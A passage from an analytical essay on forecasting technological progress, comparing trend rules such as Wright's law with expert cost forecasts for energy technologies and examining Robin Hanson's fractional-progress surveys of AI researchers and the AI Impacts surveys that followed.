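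Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, predicted this kind of error. He argued that extending past results works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree. For tasks that it can't do at all, a straight line through the scores may put success decades or centuries away, because "benchmark scores are not linear functions of time". Erdil suggested starting instead from what the human brain needs to perform the task, such as computing power and the amount of data a person sees in a lifetime. That method gave a probability of human-level AI by 2030 of 10% or more, but the argument is difficult to check, and its estimate of how hard the missing algorithms are to find spans many orders of magnitude.

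### Benchmarks and real work

Naam draws a different lesson from the same period, based on data from inside OpenAI and Google about what AI systems accomplish in the companies' research. These data give 80% horizons many times shorter than METR's tests imply. The reconstructed 26.7 hours for 1 September is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's. Between June and October, the horizon on real work at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If Naam is right, a forecaster who expected slow progress in useful work could have underestimated progress on every benchmark in this section and still have judged the technology well.

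Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, whereas real work depends on context that a newcomer lacks. People may also give an AI system jobs that nobody could finish. METR has started to measure some of this difference by including tasks that need judgement in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on tasks whose results a computer can check, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

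Revenue is a reason not to read too much into this gap, because customers pay for real work. Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach a yearly rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of the year, and in October that looked too high.

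## Would a constant-percentage rule have forecast better?

If experts make errors because they assume linear progress, a rule that assumes the same percentage change every year should forecast better than they do. Researchers have tested such rules mostly on costs, because records of the cost of a kilogram of aluminium or a watt of solar panel go back decades.

### Two rules and a battery

The simpler rule uses only the calendar. Write y for the natural logarithm of a product's cost. Then

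y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

where μ (mu) is the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling, and the shock is a random surprise such as a shortage of materials. To estimate μ, the forecaster subtracts the logarithm of the earliest cost from that of the latest and divides by the number of years between them. The forecast starts from the latest cost and adds μ for each year ahead. Shocks don't fade under this rule. If a shortage makes the product 10% dearer this year, every later forecast is 10% higher too. Researchers call this a generalised Moore's law, but "the time rule" is shorter.

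Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, replaces the calendar with cumulative production, the number of units ever made:

cost = c0 × (Q/Q0)^(−b)

Here c0 is the cost when cumulative production was Q0, Q is cumulative production at a later time, and b sets how strongly cost responds to Q. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the percentage fall per doubling, known as the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b).

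*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a paper on electric trucks, reports that the price of battery packs has fallen 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and that production has grown 60% a year. By 2024 the price was about $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage. A learning rate of 28% means that b is 0.474. At 60% growth, cumulative production doubles about every 18 months, which lowers the price by 20% a year. Past prices alone give the same 20%, so the learning curve and the constant-percentage rule both forecast $26 per kilowatt-hour for 2030.

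The rules produce different forecasts if production stops growing. If factories make as many batteries each year as they did in 2024, cumulative production in 2030 is 3.25 times its 2024 level, instead of nearly 17 times.

| Forecast price in 2030 | Production keeps growing 60% a year | Production stays at its 2024 level |
|---|---|---|
| Time rule | $26 | $26 |
| Wright's law | $26 | $57 |
| Same fall in dollars every year | zero by 2028 | zero by 2028 |

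A straight line through a falling cost soon reaches zero, as it does for solar panels, so specialists whose cost forecasts were too high can't have drawn one. They may have extended production in a straight line and then applied Wright's law, which gives the $57 figure.

Specialists forecast much higher prices for truck batteries than either rule did. The 1,100 forecasts in one database imply a price of around $100 in 2050, which the market reached 26 years early. The truck paper forecasts $27 for 2050. Getting there from $100 takes only four doublings of production, or six years at the recent pace, so the forecast allows for much slower production growth.

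### How the rules did on old data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors and chemicals to beer, with 10 to 39 years of unbroken data for each. They tested six formulas by fitting each one to the data up to a given year, forecasting the years that followed, and repeating this for every year. The formulas were the time rule, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, a formula based on yearly output alone, and two that combined several causes.

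Wright's law forecast costs best, with the constant-percentage rule close behind. The formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison. The choice of technology mattered about ten times more than the choice of formula, and beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. The square root of the error, measured as the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, rose by about 0.025 for every extra year.

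The two leading rules did almost equally well because production in nearly every series had grown at a roughly constant percentage rate. Wright's law then gives the same forecasts as the time rule, as in the battery example. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one rule forecasts too high a cost, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount. Agreement between them therefore adds little confidence. The tests show that constant-percentage rules are useful, but they didn't measure how far these rules beat linear extrapolation because none of the six formulas was a straight line in cost.

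Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* concentrated on how wrong the time rule is likely to be. They tested it on 53 technologies, using six years of past costs for each forecast, and made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. If K is the usual size of a yearly shock and the forecaster has m past yearly changes to learn from, the average squared error in the logarithm of cost, τ (tau) years ahead, is about

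K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with each year of the forecast. For solar panels, K is 0.15, so a ten-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.7 with 33 past changes and 2.3 with only five. Squared errors in the real data were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. Allowing for that raises the factor of 1.7 to 2.1.

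Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for the rule to forecast too much or too little progress up to 11 years ahead. Further out, the technologies improved slightly more slowly than the rule implied. This is some evidence against Kurzweil's view that rates of improvement often rise, since the rule would then have forecast too little progress. Nagy's team mentions evidence that improvement in information technology has sped up over longer periods, so a test that stops at 20 years may miss it.

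Technologies that improved faster were also harder to forecast. DNA sequencing costs more than halved in a typical year, but the change in any one year usually differed from that by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. For milk, the usual difference was 2%.

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast for solar panels, using prices up to 2013. Prices had fallen about 10% a year to 82 cents a watt, so the rule gives about 22 cents for 2026. Good panels cost about 13 cents in Europe this September, or roughly 9 cents in 2013 money. The forecast was more than twice that, an error of about the size their method implies after 13 years. It was close to the higher American price.

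Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, ran similar tests of Wright's law on solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Most later costs for the first three fell inside the forecasts' 95% ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers, which had a short and erratic record, were less accurate. But the tests used the amount of each technology that people later installed. A forecaster at the time would have had to guess that amount, and specialists' guesses for solar power were far too low.

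Way and colleagues also looked at 2,905 projections in which nine teams of energy modellers estimated how fast the cost of building solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The table shows how much of the 2010 cost would have been left after ten years at each rate.

| | Yearly fall in cost | Share of 2010 cost left in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77% |
| Most optimistic projection | under 6% | over 54% |
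| Long-run trend | about 10% | 35% |
| Actual | 15% | 20% |

The average projection ended up nearly four times too high, while continuing the long-run trend would have been less than twice too high. These were projections for policy scenarios, not forecasts, and the modellers knew about compounding. Many of their models contained Wright's law, but with cost floors and limits on construction like those that held back other solar projections. Actual costs repeatedly fell below the floors. The team did not use such floors and knows of no evidence for them.

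### Rules against experts

A fair comparison of rules and experts needs the same technology, the same starting year and a known outcome. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, found six energy technologies that met these conditions. For each one, they compared expert elicitations with four versions of the trend rules, some based on time and some on cumulative production. The rules used only data from before the forecast, and the outcome was the observed cost in 2019, at most ten years later.

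The rules forecast 2019 costs better than the experts did. The rules' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the outcome nine times in ten, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Their median forecasts were also closer to the average 2019 cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study from an Italian climate research centre. Some of the experts' ranges did include the actual cost, and the team warns against concluding that rules outperform experts in general. Six technologies are a small sample, and they aren't independent tests, because the same subsidies and climate policies helped several of them at once.

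The experts were also too sure of themselves. When Meng and colleagues forecast the 2030 costs of ten technologies with both methods, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the rules'. Overconfidence would cause actual costs to fall outside the experts' ranges more often, even if their central estimates were as good as the rules'. It needs a different remedy from straight-line thinking.

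For five of the six technologies, though, both methods forecast higher costs than the actual 2019 figure. The rules have compounding built in, but they still predicted too little progress because costs began to fall faster than before. Meng and colleagues attribute this to change across the energy sector, as policy, public opinion and markets all moved in favour of the new technologies. An expert who understood exponential growth perfectly but did not foresee that shift would have made the same mistake. Straight-line thinking could therefore explain only the amount by which the experts' errors exceeded those of the rules.

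The same thing happened with wind power on a larger scale. Berkeley Lab reported that by 2020 wind costs were below even the "low cost" figures to which specialists surveyed in 2015 had given a 10% chance. Over the five years before 2020, the learning rate for onshore wind was 35 to 46%, two to four times its long-term average (Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*). Someone who applied Wright's law with the long-term rate in 2015 would also have forecast too little progress.

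*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that when the researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the specialists' cost forecasts were 50% lower than in 2015. The specialists now expected costs to fall a further 37 to 49% by 2050, which is only about 1.5 to 2% a year. They had lowered their starting point but still expected progress to slow.

As with the earlier solar projections, some of the error comes from out-of-date starting costs. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) compared their own trend forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 large climate and energy models. For solar power, 85% of the scenarios had higher costs in 2040 than the trend forecast. Many of them started from a current cost that was too high, and once Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected it, most scenarios agreed with the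 median trend forecast. These modellers were assuming about the right percentage decline but applying it to an old cost. The dates and costs they forecast would look as if they didn't understand exponential growth.

### Technologies that stopped improving, or never started

Every test so far used technologies with long records, and a product usually has a long record because it succeeded. Nagy's team required at least ten unbroken years of both prices and production. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. They judged this from each technology's full record, including years after the simulated forecasts, which someone choosing a technology to back in 1970 could not have done.

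Of the 53 remaining technologies, 39 were chemicals or metals, many with price data ending in 1972. Only five had costs falling by 30% a year or more: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Kurzweil's argument is about technologies like these five, so there is much less evidence on it than one might expect from 6,391 forecasts. The forecasts also overlap heavily, so a single unusual decade in one industry affects dozens of them.

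The cost of nuclear power in the United States rose by a factor of two or three over the period that Farmer and Lafond plotted. For several decades, specialists' forecasts of that cost were too low by roughly a factor of three. Extending the trend would have improved these forecasts too, but by raising them. Way and colleagues think that the costs of most technologies stay roughly constant after inflation. The cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide, for example, has not declined in 50 years of commercial use. A government that cut every expert cost estimate to allow for exponential progress would badly underestimate the cost of reactors and carbon capture.

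A percentage trend in cost can also fade when some parts of the cost fall more slowly than others. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of solar and wind power into equipment and everything else, such as cables, permits and installation. For solar, both parts have fallen about 12% a year. For wind, turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, while the other costs have not fallen, probably because larger turbines are harder to install.

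Suppose a wind farm costs $1,440 per kilowatt, the 2022 average across the countries Baumgärtner and Farmer studied, and the turbine accounts for half of that. If the turbine gets 4% cheaper each year and the other costs stay the same, the total falls 2% in the first year. As the turbine's share shrinks, the yearly fall drops to about 1% after 25 years, when the total is $980. Had the total kept falling 2% a year, it would be $870. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the price of wind electricity to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Farmer also co-wrote the 2022 paper that found no evidence for cost floors, but the wind floor comes from three decades of data on one component, whereas many modellers' floors were guesses.

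Trends can speed up, too. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launches, finds that Wright's law fits their cost closely, but that the cost has probably fallen faster per doubling since about 2010. A forecaster has to decide whether the newer rate will last. For hard disks, whose capacity growth fell from 40% a year to 13%, extrapolating the long recent record would have overestimated capacity.

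Forecasting how much of a technology people will install is riskier than forecasting what it costs. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extended solar power's growth at a constant percentage and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Solar now supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, and electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar's share of energy is about 2%. The forecast was around ten times too high. They also quoted an ambitious IEA scenario in which solar panels would supply 16% of electricity in 2050, a share the world will probably pass long before then. In this case the constant-percentage rule missed by more than the specialists did, and in the opposite direction.

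Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would provide all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth must slow before then. If Wright's law is the better rule, slower building will also mean slower price falls. For 2050, the constant-percentage rule gives solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible rates of building. Nobody yet knows which rule will hold up once growth slows, because production was still growing exponentially in almost all the past data.

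#### No record to extend

Both rules need past data, and many of the most important forecasts are about technologies that have none. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power station, so nobody can measure its learning rate, as *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) points out. The paper cites an expert survey that suggests a rate of 8 to 20%. After ten doublings of the number of plants built, a roughly thousandfold increase, a rate of 8% would leave 43% of the original cost and a rate of 20% would leave 11%. Measured rates for ordinary nuclear reactors range from 2 to 15%, and some researchers have found that costs rose with experience.

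Even when the learning rate is known, cost forecasts for a young technology can differ widely, depending on reasonable assumptions about how learning spreads. *The structure of technological learning* shows this for electrolysers. A forecaster must decide, for example, whether a factory in one region lowers costs in another, and whether experience with one design lowers the cost of others.

Some goals, such as the Millennium Prize problems, have no cost or production to record. But where a technology resembles older ones, experts can supply what its record lacks. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts only about the technology as it was, which experts can describe reliably. The questions covered how complex its components were and how much each one needed customising for its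 site. The researchers then estimated its rate of progress from the learning rates of existing technologies with similar traits. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and solar plants that concentrate sunlight with mirrors, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83 to 100%.

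## Asking how fast progress is now instead of when it will arrive

The geothermal researchers asked experts about a technology's current state and worked out its future themselves. In 2012, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had suggested a similar approach for AI. Most surveys of AI researchers use a *calendar-date question*, which asks what year something will happen or how likely it is by a given year. Hanson preferred a *current-rate question*, which asks how much progress people are making now, and he calculated the date from the answers.

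### Hanson's calculation

Hanson worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he attended a conference on probability in AI, his old speciality, and considered how far the field had come in two decades. He was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges thought that 601 of its 2,247 sentences were true and that 178 mentioned something important.

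Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that his area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from where it stood twenty years earlier to human-level ability. An answer of this kind is a *fractional-progress estimate*. A few other veterans at the conference gave about the same figure, and like Hanson they had noticed no acceleration. The rest is division. If a field covers a share f of the distance in T years and keeps the same pace, the whole journey takes

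T / f

years, of which T have already passed. An answer of 5% in 20 years gives 400 years in total, with 380 still to go. An answer of 10% gives 200 and 180. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away "at current rates of progress", and perhaps many centuries. He asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years before, because anyone who defines a field in hindsight can pick the parts that went well.

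In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, published in 2019 by AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence about the future of AI, Hanson explained why he trusts researchers' answers about the pace of progress more than their predicted dates. He said people think about distant, abstract things in simple terms and forget the messy details. Most people expect to have a happy marriage, but when asked whether a particular relationship will go well next week, they think of everything that still has to be sorted out. Similarly, a researcher who has spent twenty years on one set of problems remembers the obstacles that remain. Hanson added that the past is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar.

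According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), asking experts about past progress also leaves less room for the planning fallacy, which affects people's forecasts of their own projects. But the experts have to turn two decades of memories into a percentage, which adds its own error.

That error may be large. In 2013 Boi Faltings told Hanson that constraint satisfaction programs, which solve problems such as fitting a timetable to many rules at once, had passed human level before 1993. In 2015 Francesca Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said her field had covered 10% of the distance to human level in twenty years and was slowing down. Their specialities are so close that they probably had different tasks in mind when they thought of human level.

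By 2017 Hanson had answers from about 15 people. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) puts the median wait implied by those answers at 372 years from 2020. A single answer of 5%, given in 2012, produces exactly that figure, because it implies 400 years in total, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020.

Hanson's fifteen acquaintances are a weak sample, and Open Philanthropy objected that they were just the people he happened to ask. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, wondered whether he somehow inspired agreement, since he asked in conversation and the answers matched his own view. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, also noted that the answers were far from the results of surveys at the time that asked for dates, in which AI researchers expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years. She proposed putting Hanson's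 question to a larger group.

### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues did this the next year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that they invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and that 352 people, or 21%, took part. Each participant received a random selection of the questions, and 111 answered the ones about past progress.

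The wording, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces, was more careful than Hanson's. Participants named the research area they had worked in longest and said for how many years. They then considered three points:

- A, where the area was when they started;
- B, where it was now;
- C, where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the area's tasks.

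The experts estimated what share of the distance from A to C the field had covered by B. Finally, they said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area.

AI Impacts divided each respondent's years in a field by the percentage they gave. An answer of 13% from someone with six years in a field implies about 46 years in total, with 40 still to go from 2016, or 36 from 2020. That was also the median of the 107 usable answers. AI Impacts left out people who said their field had already reached human level. The table shows how the result changes with the respondents' experience.

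| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, nearly all with 20 years in the field | about 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more | 8 | 142 years |

So a larger sample and better wording removed most of the gap, and experience accounts for much of the rest, though eight people are too few to tell how much.

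Survey participants also estimated how many years it would be until there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median was 40 years, or 2056, the same year that the fractional-progress estimates imply.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because a date for machines that do everything should be later than a date for the typical subfield if progress is steady and general ability needs most of the subfields. The answers were also inconsistent in another way. People who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied a median wait of 32 years, while people who named a narrow speciality implied 44, although a whole field can hardly reach human level before its parts do. The 36-year figure also depends on who took part. The typical participant had a career of six years. A survey of people with at least ten years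 in the field would have implied 86 years, and there would have been no match.

When people were asked for dates directly, though, Grace and colleagues found that seniority didn't predict their answers. Newcomers and veterans therefore expected human-level AI at about the same time, but the same division applied to their accounts of the past gave waits that differed by a factor of about six. Hanson would say that the veterans knew their field's past better and that the dates were guesswork. Alternatively, the division itself may make veterans look pessimistic.

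### When the pace is changing

The division assumes that the pace stays the same. AI Impacts lists this first among its assumptions and adds that the true wait is shorter if progress is speeding up. Among the 2016 participants, 67% said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and 10% said the opposite.

In 2012, none of Hanson's respondents had noticed progress accelerating. Of the six who commented on the pace between 2014 and 2016, four had noticed an acceleration and two a slowdown. Three of those four said the speed-up had begun only in the previous few years, when neural networks started to win competitions in image and speech recognition.

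Suppose an expert reports 5% or 10% progress in the past twenty years, and the yearly pace has been growing by a constant percentage and will keep doing so. The table shows how much longer the technology would take to arrive, depending on how fast the pace grows.

| Second decade compared with the first | Years to go after an answer of 5% | Years to go after an answer of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Same pace | 380 | 180 |
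| 1.2 times as fast | 105 | 72 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 60 | 44 |
| Twice as fast | 39 | 30 |
| Three times as fast | 26 | 20 |

If the pace of progress doubles each decade, Hanson's 380 years become 39, which is about what AI researchers said when he or anyone else asked them for a date. Doubling each decade means growing by only 7% a year. As Kurzweil argued, someone working in the field could easily miss that growth and describe the pace as steady. Grace similarly suggested in 2015 that researchers might expect steady exponential growth and still answer that there had been no acceleration, because they don't use the word for that.

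The same arithmetic explains part of the gap between newcomers and veterans. Suppose the pace of a field doubles every decade and a veteran of twenty years correctly reports 10% progress. At that average rate, the remaining 90% would take 180 more years. A colleague with five years in the field, who has seen only the fastest part, would correctly report about 4%, which implies 115 more years. The newcomer's estimate is closer, but both are far above the 30 years the field will need if the acceleration continues. The gap in the survey was much wider, so either the acceleration was sharper or, as AI Impacts also suggests, newcomers overrate the progress they have seen.

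AI Impacts asked participants which half of their career had seen faster progress, but not how much faster. The table shows that this missing number affects the forecast more than the percentage they gave. At a constant pace, doubling that percentage from 5% to 10% roughly halves the wait, but a second decade only 1.2 times as fast as the first shortens it by more than half.

None of this shows whether an acceleration will last. AI Impacts points out that a recent burst may not be typical of the future, in which case the veterans' longer estimates would be the better guide. A forecaster can damp the trend here too, by assuming that the pace will stop rising after a few years.

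### A thousand times more computing every twenty years

In an article based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, Mark Xu objected that estimates made "at current rates of progress" don't account for what caused the progress. In the twenty years that Hanson's first respondents looked back on, the computing available for AI research grew roughly a thousandfold. For the field to continue as before for another 372 years, that growth would have to continue too.

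Xu and Shulman estimated how much computing a single AI system would use at the end of Hanson's 372-year wait. They assumed that budgets grow with the world economy, at 3.5% a year, and that the cost of computing keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years. Over that time, budgets would become about 10⁵ times larger and each dollar would buy about 10⁴⁸ times more computing, for a combined increase of 10⁵³ times. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations, so the future system would use about 10⁷⁶.

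They knew that the cost of computing can't fall that far, because the trend would run past physical limits, and they used the figure to test the premise. Evolution produced human intelligence with vastly less than 10⁷⁶ operations' worth of trial and error, so a method that implies people will need that much to design it deliberately is probably wrong somewhere.

Xu and Shulman attributed the mistake to the scale used to measure progress, and illustrated it with a savings account. An account that starts with $1 and earns 10% a year reaches $10 billion after about 241 years. It reaches $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, after 217 years, and the other nine-tenths take only 24 more. Someone who multiplied 217 by ten would expect the whole process to take about 2,170 years, nine times too long. On a logarithmic scale, the account is a tenth of the way there when it holds $10, after 24 years, and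 multiplying 24 by ten gives roughly the right answer.

This is the same choice of scale that made the country with 100 gigawatts either 10% or 67% of the way to 1,000. Hanson's respondents gave percentages without saying how they measured them. Xu and Shulman think people's sense of how far AI has come works more like the dollar balance, with most of the apparent progress coming at the end. For example, they think most people would rate an AI with the abilities of a chimpanzee as much less than 90% of the way to human level. But chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans, and after more than 90% of the growth in brain size.

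One reply is that progress was limited by a lack of ideas rather than computing. In that case, a thousand times more computing may have contributed little to the 5%, and the rest would not require another 10⁵³ times more. The people who took the 2016 survey mostly disagreed. AI Impacts told 64 of them that hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years and asked how much less progress there would have been if costs had fallen by a factor of 5, about half as far on a logarithmic scale. The median answer was 50% less.

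If that answer is right, and half the logarithmic gain in hardware gives half the progress, then progress is proportional to the logarithm of computing. Since computing grows exponentially, progress would be a straight line in time, as Hanson assumed. But a field that covers 5% of the distance for every thousandfold increase in computing would need twenty such increases, or 10⁶⁰ times as much computing, to cover all of it. The researchers' view of hardware and the 5% estimates can't easily both be right.

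Hanson didn't reply to a draft of the objection, but he had accepted part of its premise in earlier writing. In the post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, he suggested that better hardware may make better algorithms possible, because researchers can't test most of their ideas on slower machines. In another post, *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he converted years into doublings of the world economy. Three centuries, the middle of his range, would contain about twenty doublings at one every fifteen years. If the economy began to double every month, he expected AI to speed up in proportion, so ten doublings' worth of progress would take ten months.

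So Hanson was also counting research resources, with calendar years as a stand-in. His count differs from Xu and Shulman's because he used the economy, which takes fifteen years to double, whereas at their rate computing per dollar grows about ninetyfold in that time. He also expected hardware to improve more slowly in the coming decades than in the past, which would delay AI further.

The objection is much weaker against the other results. The eight veterans' answers implied 142 years, which at Xu and Shulman's two growth rates would bring a system with about 10⁴³ operations. They call this extremely high, though more arguable. The overall answer of 36 years implies only about 160,000 times more computing than in 2020, which isn't absurd. They object to that figure because spending on the largest AI systems had recently grown far faster than the economy and couldn't do so for decades.

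### Which subfields got there?

Hanson's respondents named their subfields, so we can check which of those subfields have since reached human level. The next table lists nine of the answers, with details from AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), and gives the year in which each subfield would reach human level at a constant pace. Nobody fixed a test of human level in advance, so the last column is a rough judgement.

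| Subfield, respondent and year | Share covered in 20 years | Pace | Date at constant pace | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing (Cardie, 2013) | 20% | not recorded | 2093 | Reached for most tasks |
| Language (Kautz, 2016) | 10% | faster in last 5 years | 2196 | Reached for most tasks |
| Knowledge representation (Shanahan, 2012) | 10% | steady | 2192 | Largely reached, by other methods |
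| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | steady | 2392 | Disputed |
| Big data analysis (Kelley, 2015) | 5% | faster in last 2–3 years | 2395 | Partly reached |
| Robotics (Legault, 2016) | 5% | faster in last 5 years | 2396 | Not reached |
| Robotic grasping (Dollar, 2014) | under 1% | faster | after 3990 | Not reached |
| Computer-assisted training (Hall, 2013) | under 1% | not recorded | after 3990 | Disputed |
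| Explanations that people understand (Husfeldt, 2017) | under 0.5% | not recorded | after 5990 | Fluent, but not always right |

Language is the clearest case. In 2014 Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told Hanson that translation and speech recognition had become usable but that "deeper question answering" still had far to go. AI systems now answer research-level mathematics questions written in ordinary English. Commercial systems also routinely describe short videos, a task the program at the 2012 conference got right about a quarter of the time. The dates of 2093 and 2196 were wrong by roughly 70 and 170 years.

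In robotics, by contrast, Dollar and Legault gave low figures for their fields, and robots still can't handle unfamiliar objects as well as people do. So the percentages gave some indication of which fields were further along, even where the dates calculated from them were useless. But they weren't reliable for that either, as Husfeldt's answer shows. In 2017, explaining things to people seemed further from human level than almost anything else on the list, and a few years later chatbots were doing it for millions of users.

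Analogical reasoning is harder to judge. In 2023 psychologists reported that GPT-3 solved several kinds of analogy puzzle at least as well as university students. Mitchell and a colleague replied the next year that such models did much worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, while people still did well. The models they tested are now old, but in this dispute the judgment of the models' ability depended heavily on what each expert counted as the task.

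Knowledge representation raises a different problem. In 1992 researchers in that field were mostly writing down facts and rules in formal logic so that programs could reason with them. That work didn't lead to human-level ability, and it became largely unnecessary for that purpose once language models acquired broad knowledge by training on text. The blog post *AGI Timelines* (2016) had already argued that if success in one subfield can make others obsolete, the median subfield is a poor guide to when general ability will arrive. Training large neural networks on text has since transformed language, knowledge representation and explanation together, whereas Hanson's method counted progress in each separately.

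Hanson hasn't accepted that recent AI refutes him. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written after GPT-3 had appeared, he gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and offered to bet that it wouldn't come within thirty years. He wrote that impressive demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and that one of them led him to leave graduate school in 1983. He would rather watch the share of the world economy spent on AI, which he described as very low and rising very slowly. The share is still low. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, about a thousandth of world output. But after almost fivefold growth in 2025, it is no longer rising slowly.

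The calendar-date forecasts from 2016 did better on language. Grace and colleagues' participants gave AI an even chance of translating as well as an amateur human translator by 2024 and of writing high-school essays by 2026. The first date was about right and the second was perhaps three years too late. Their other forecasts were less accurate. Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* gives the dated milestones a Brier score of 0.21, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. It is too early to judge the headline date of 2056.

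This comparison of the two kinds of question isn't clean, because the milestones were narrow tasks, Hanson asked about whole fields, and different people answered. Hanson's respondents described past progress, and several said the pace was rising. The dates 2093 and 2392 come from an analyst's calculation that assumed a constant pace, not from the respondents' forecasts, so 2392 is no evidence that AI researchers assume constant progress.

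Kautz's answer shows how much the extra information could have improved a forecast. In 2016 he told Hanson that language had come 10% of the way in twenty years, with a noticeable acceleration in the last five. If he had been asked how large the acceleration was and had said that half of the progress came in those five years, his answer would have fit a pace that grows by about 13% a year. If that growth had continued, the field would have reached human level in about 2034. That forecast is around ten years too late, while the one based on a constant pace is 170 years too late.

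## Other ways of asking and what they change

One more question in 2016 could have made Kautz's forecast much more useful. But changing a question can also change people's answers without making them more accurate, and researchers need to know the right answer to tell whether accuracy improved. Most comparisons of question formats in technology forecasting concern events that haven't happened yet, so they show that wording affects the answers but not which wording produces more accurate ones.

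### Two ways to ask for a date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment within AI Impacts' October 2023 repeat survey, which had 2,778 AI researchers as participants. Each participant received one of two versions of every question about timing, at random. One version gave a probability (10%, 50% or 90%) and asked in how many years a milestone would be that likely. The other gave a number of years, usually 10, 20 or 50, and asked how likely the milestone was by then. Because the versions were assigned at random, the two groups should have held the same beliefs on average.

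One milestone was machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People who were asked for a number of years gave this an even chance of happening within 17 years, while people who were asked for its probability within a stated number of years gave it an even chance within 34. The second wording also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

| What the 2023 survey asked about | Wait in years |
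|---|---|
| Every task: years until an even chance | 17 |
| Every task: chances within stated numbers of years | 34 |
| Every task: both versions combined | 24 |
| Every occupation: both versions combined | 93 |
| The researcher's own area: past progress continued at a constant pace | 19 |

In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote that they didn't know which version was more accurate and gave both equal weight, so the combined answer of 24 years, or 2047, is a compromise between two wordings. The final paper treats the gap as evidence against the forecasts, since a seemingly unimportant change in a question shouldn't double the answer. The effect of wording can be far larger for very unlikely events. Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 tournament, asked college graduates about the risk of human extinction from AI in two ways. The answers were lower by a factor of nearly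 a million when the question included example odds of other rare events.

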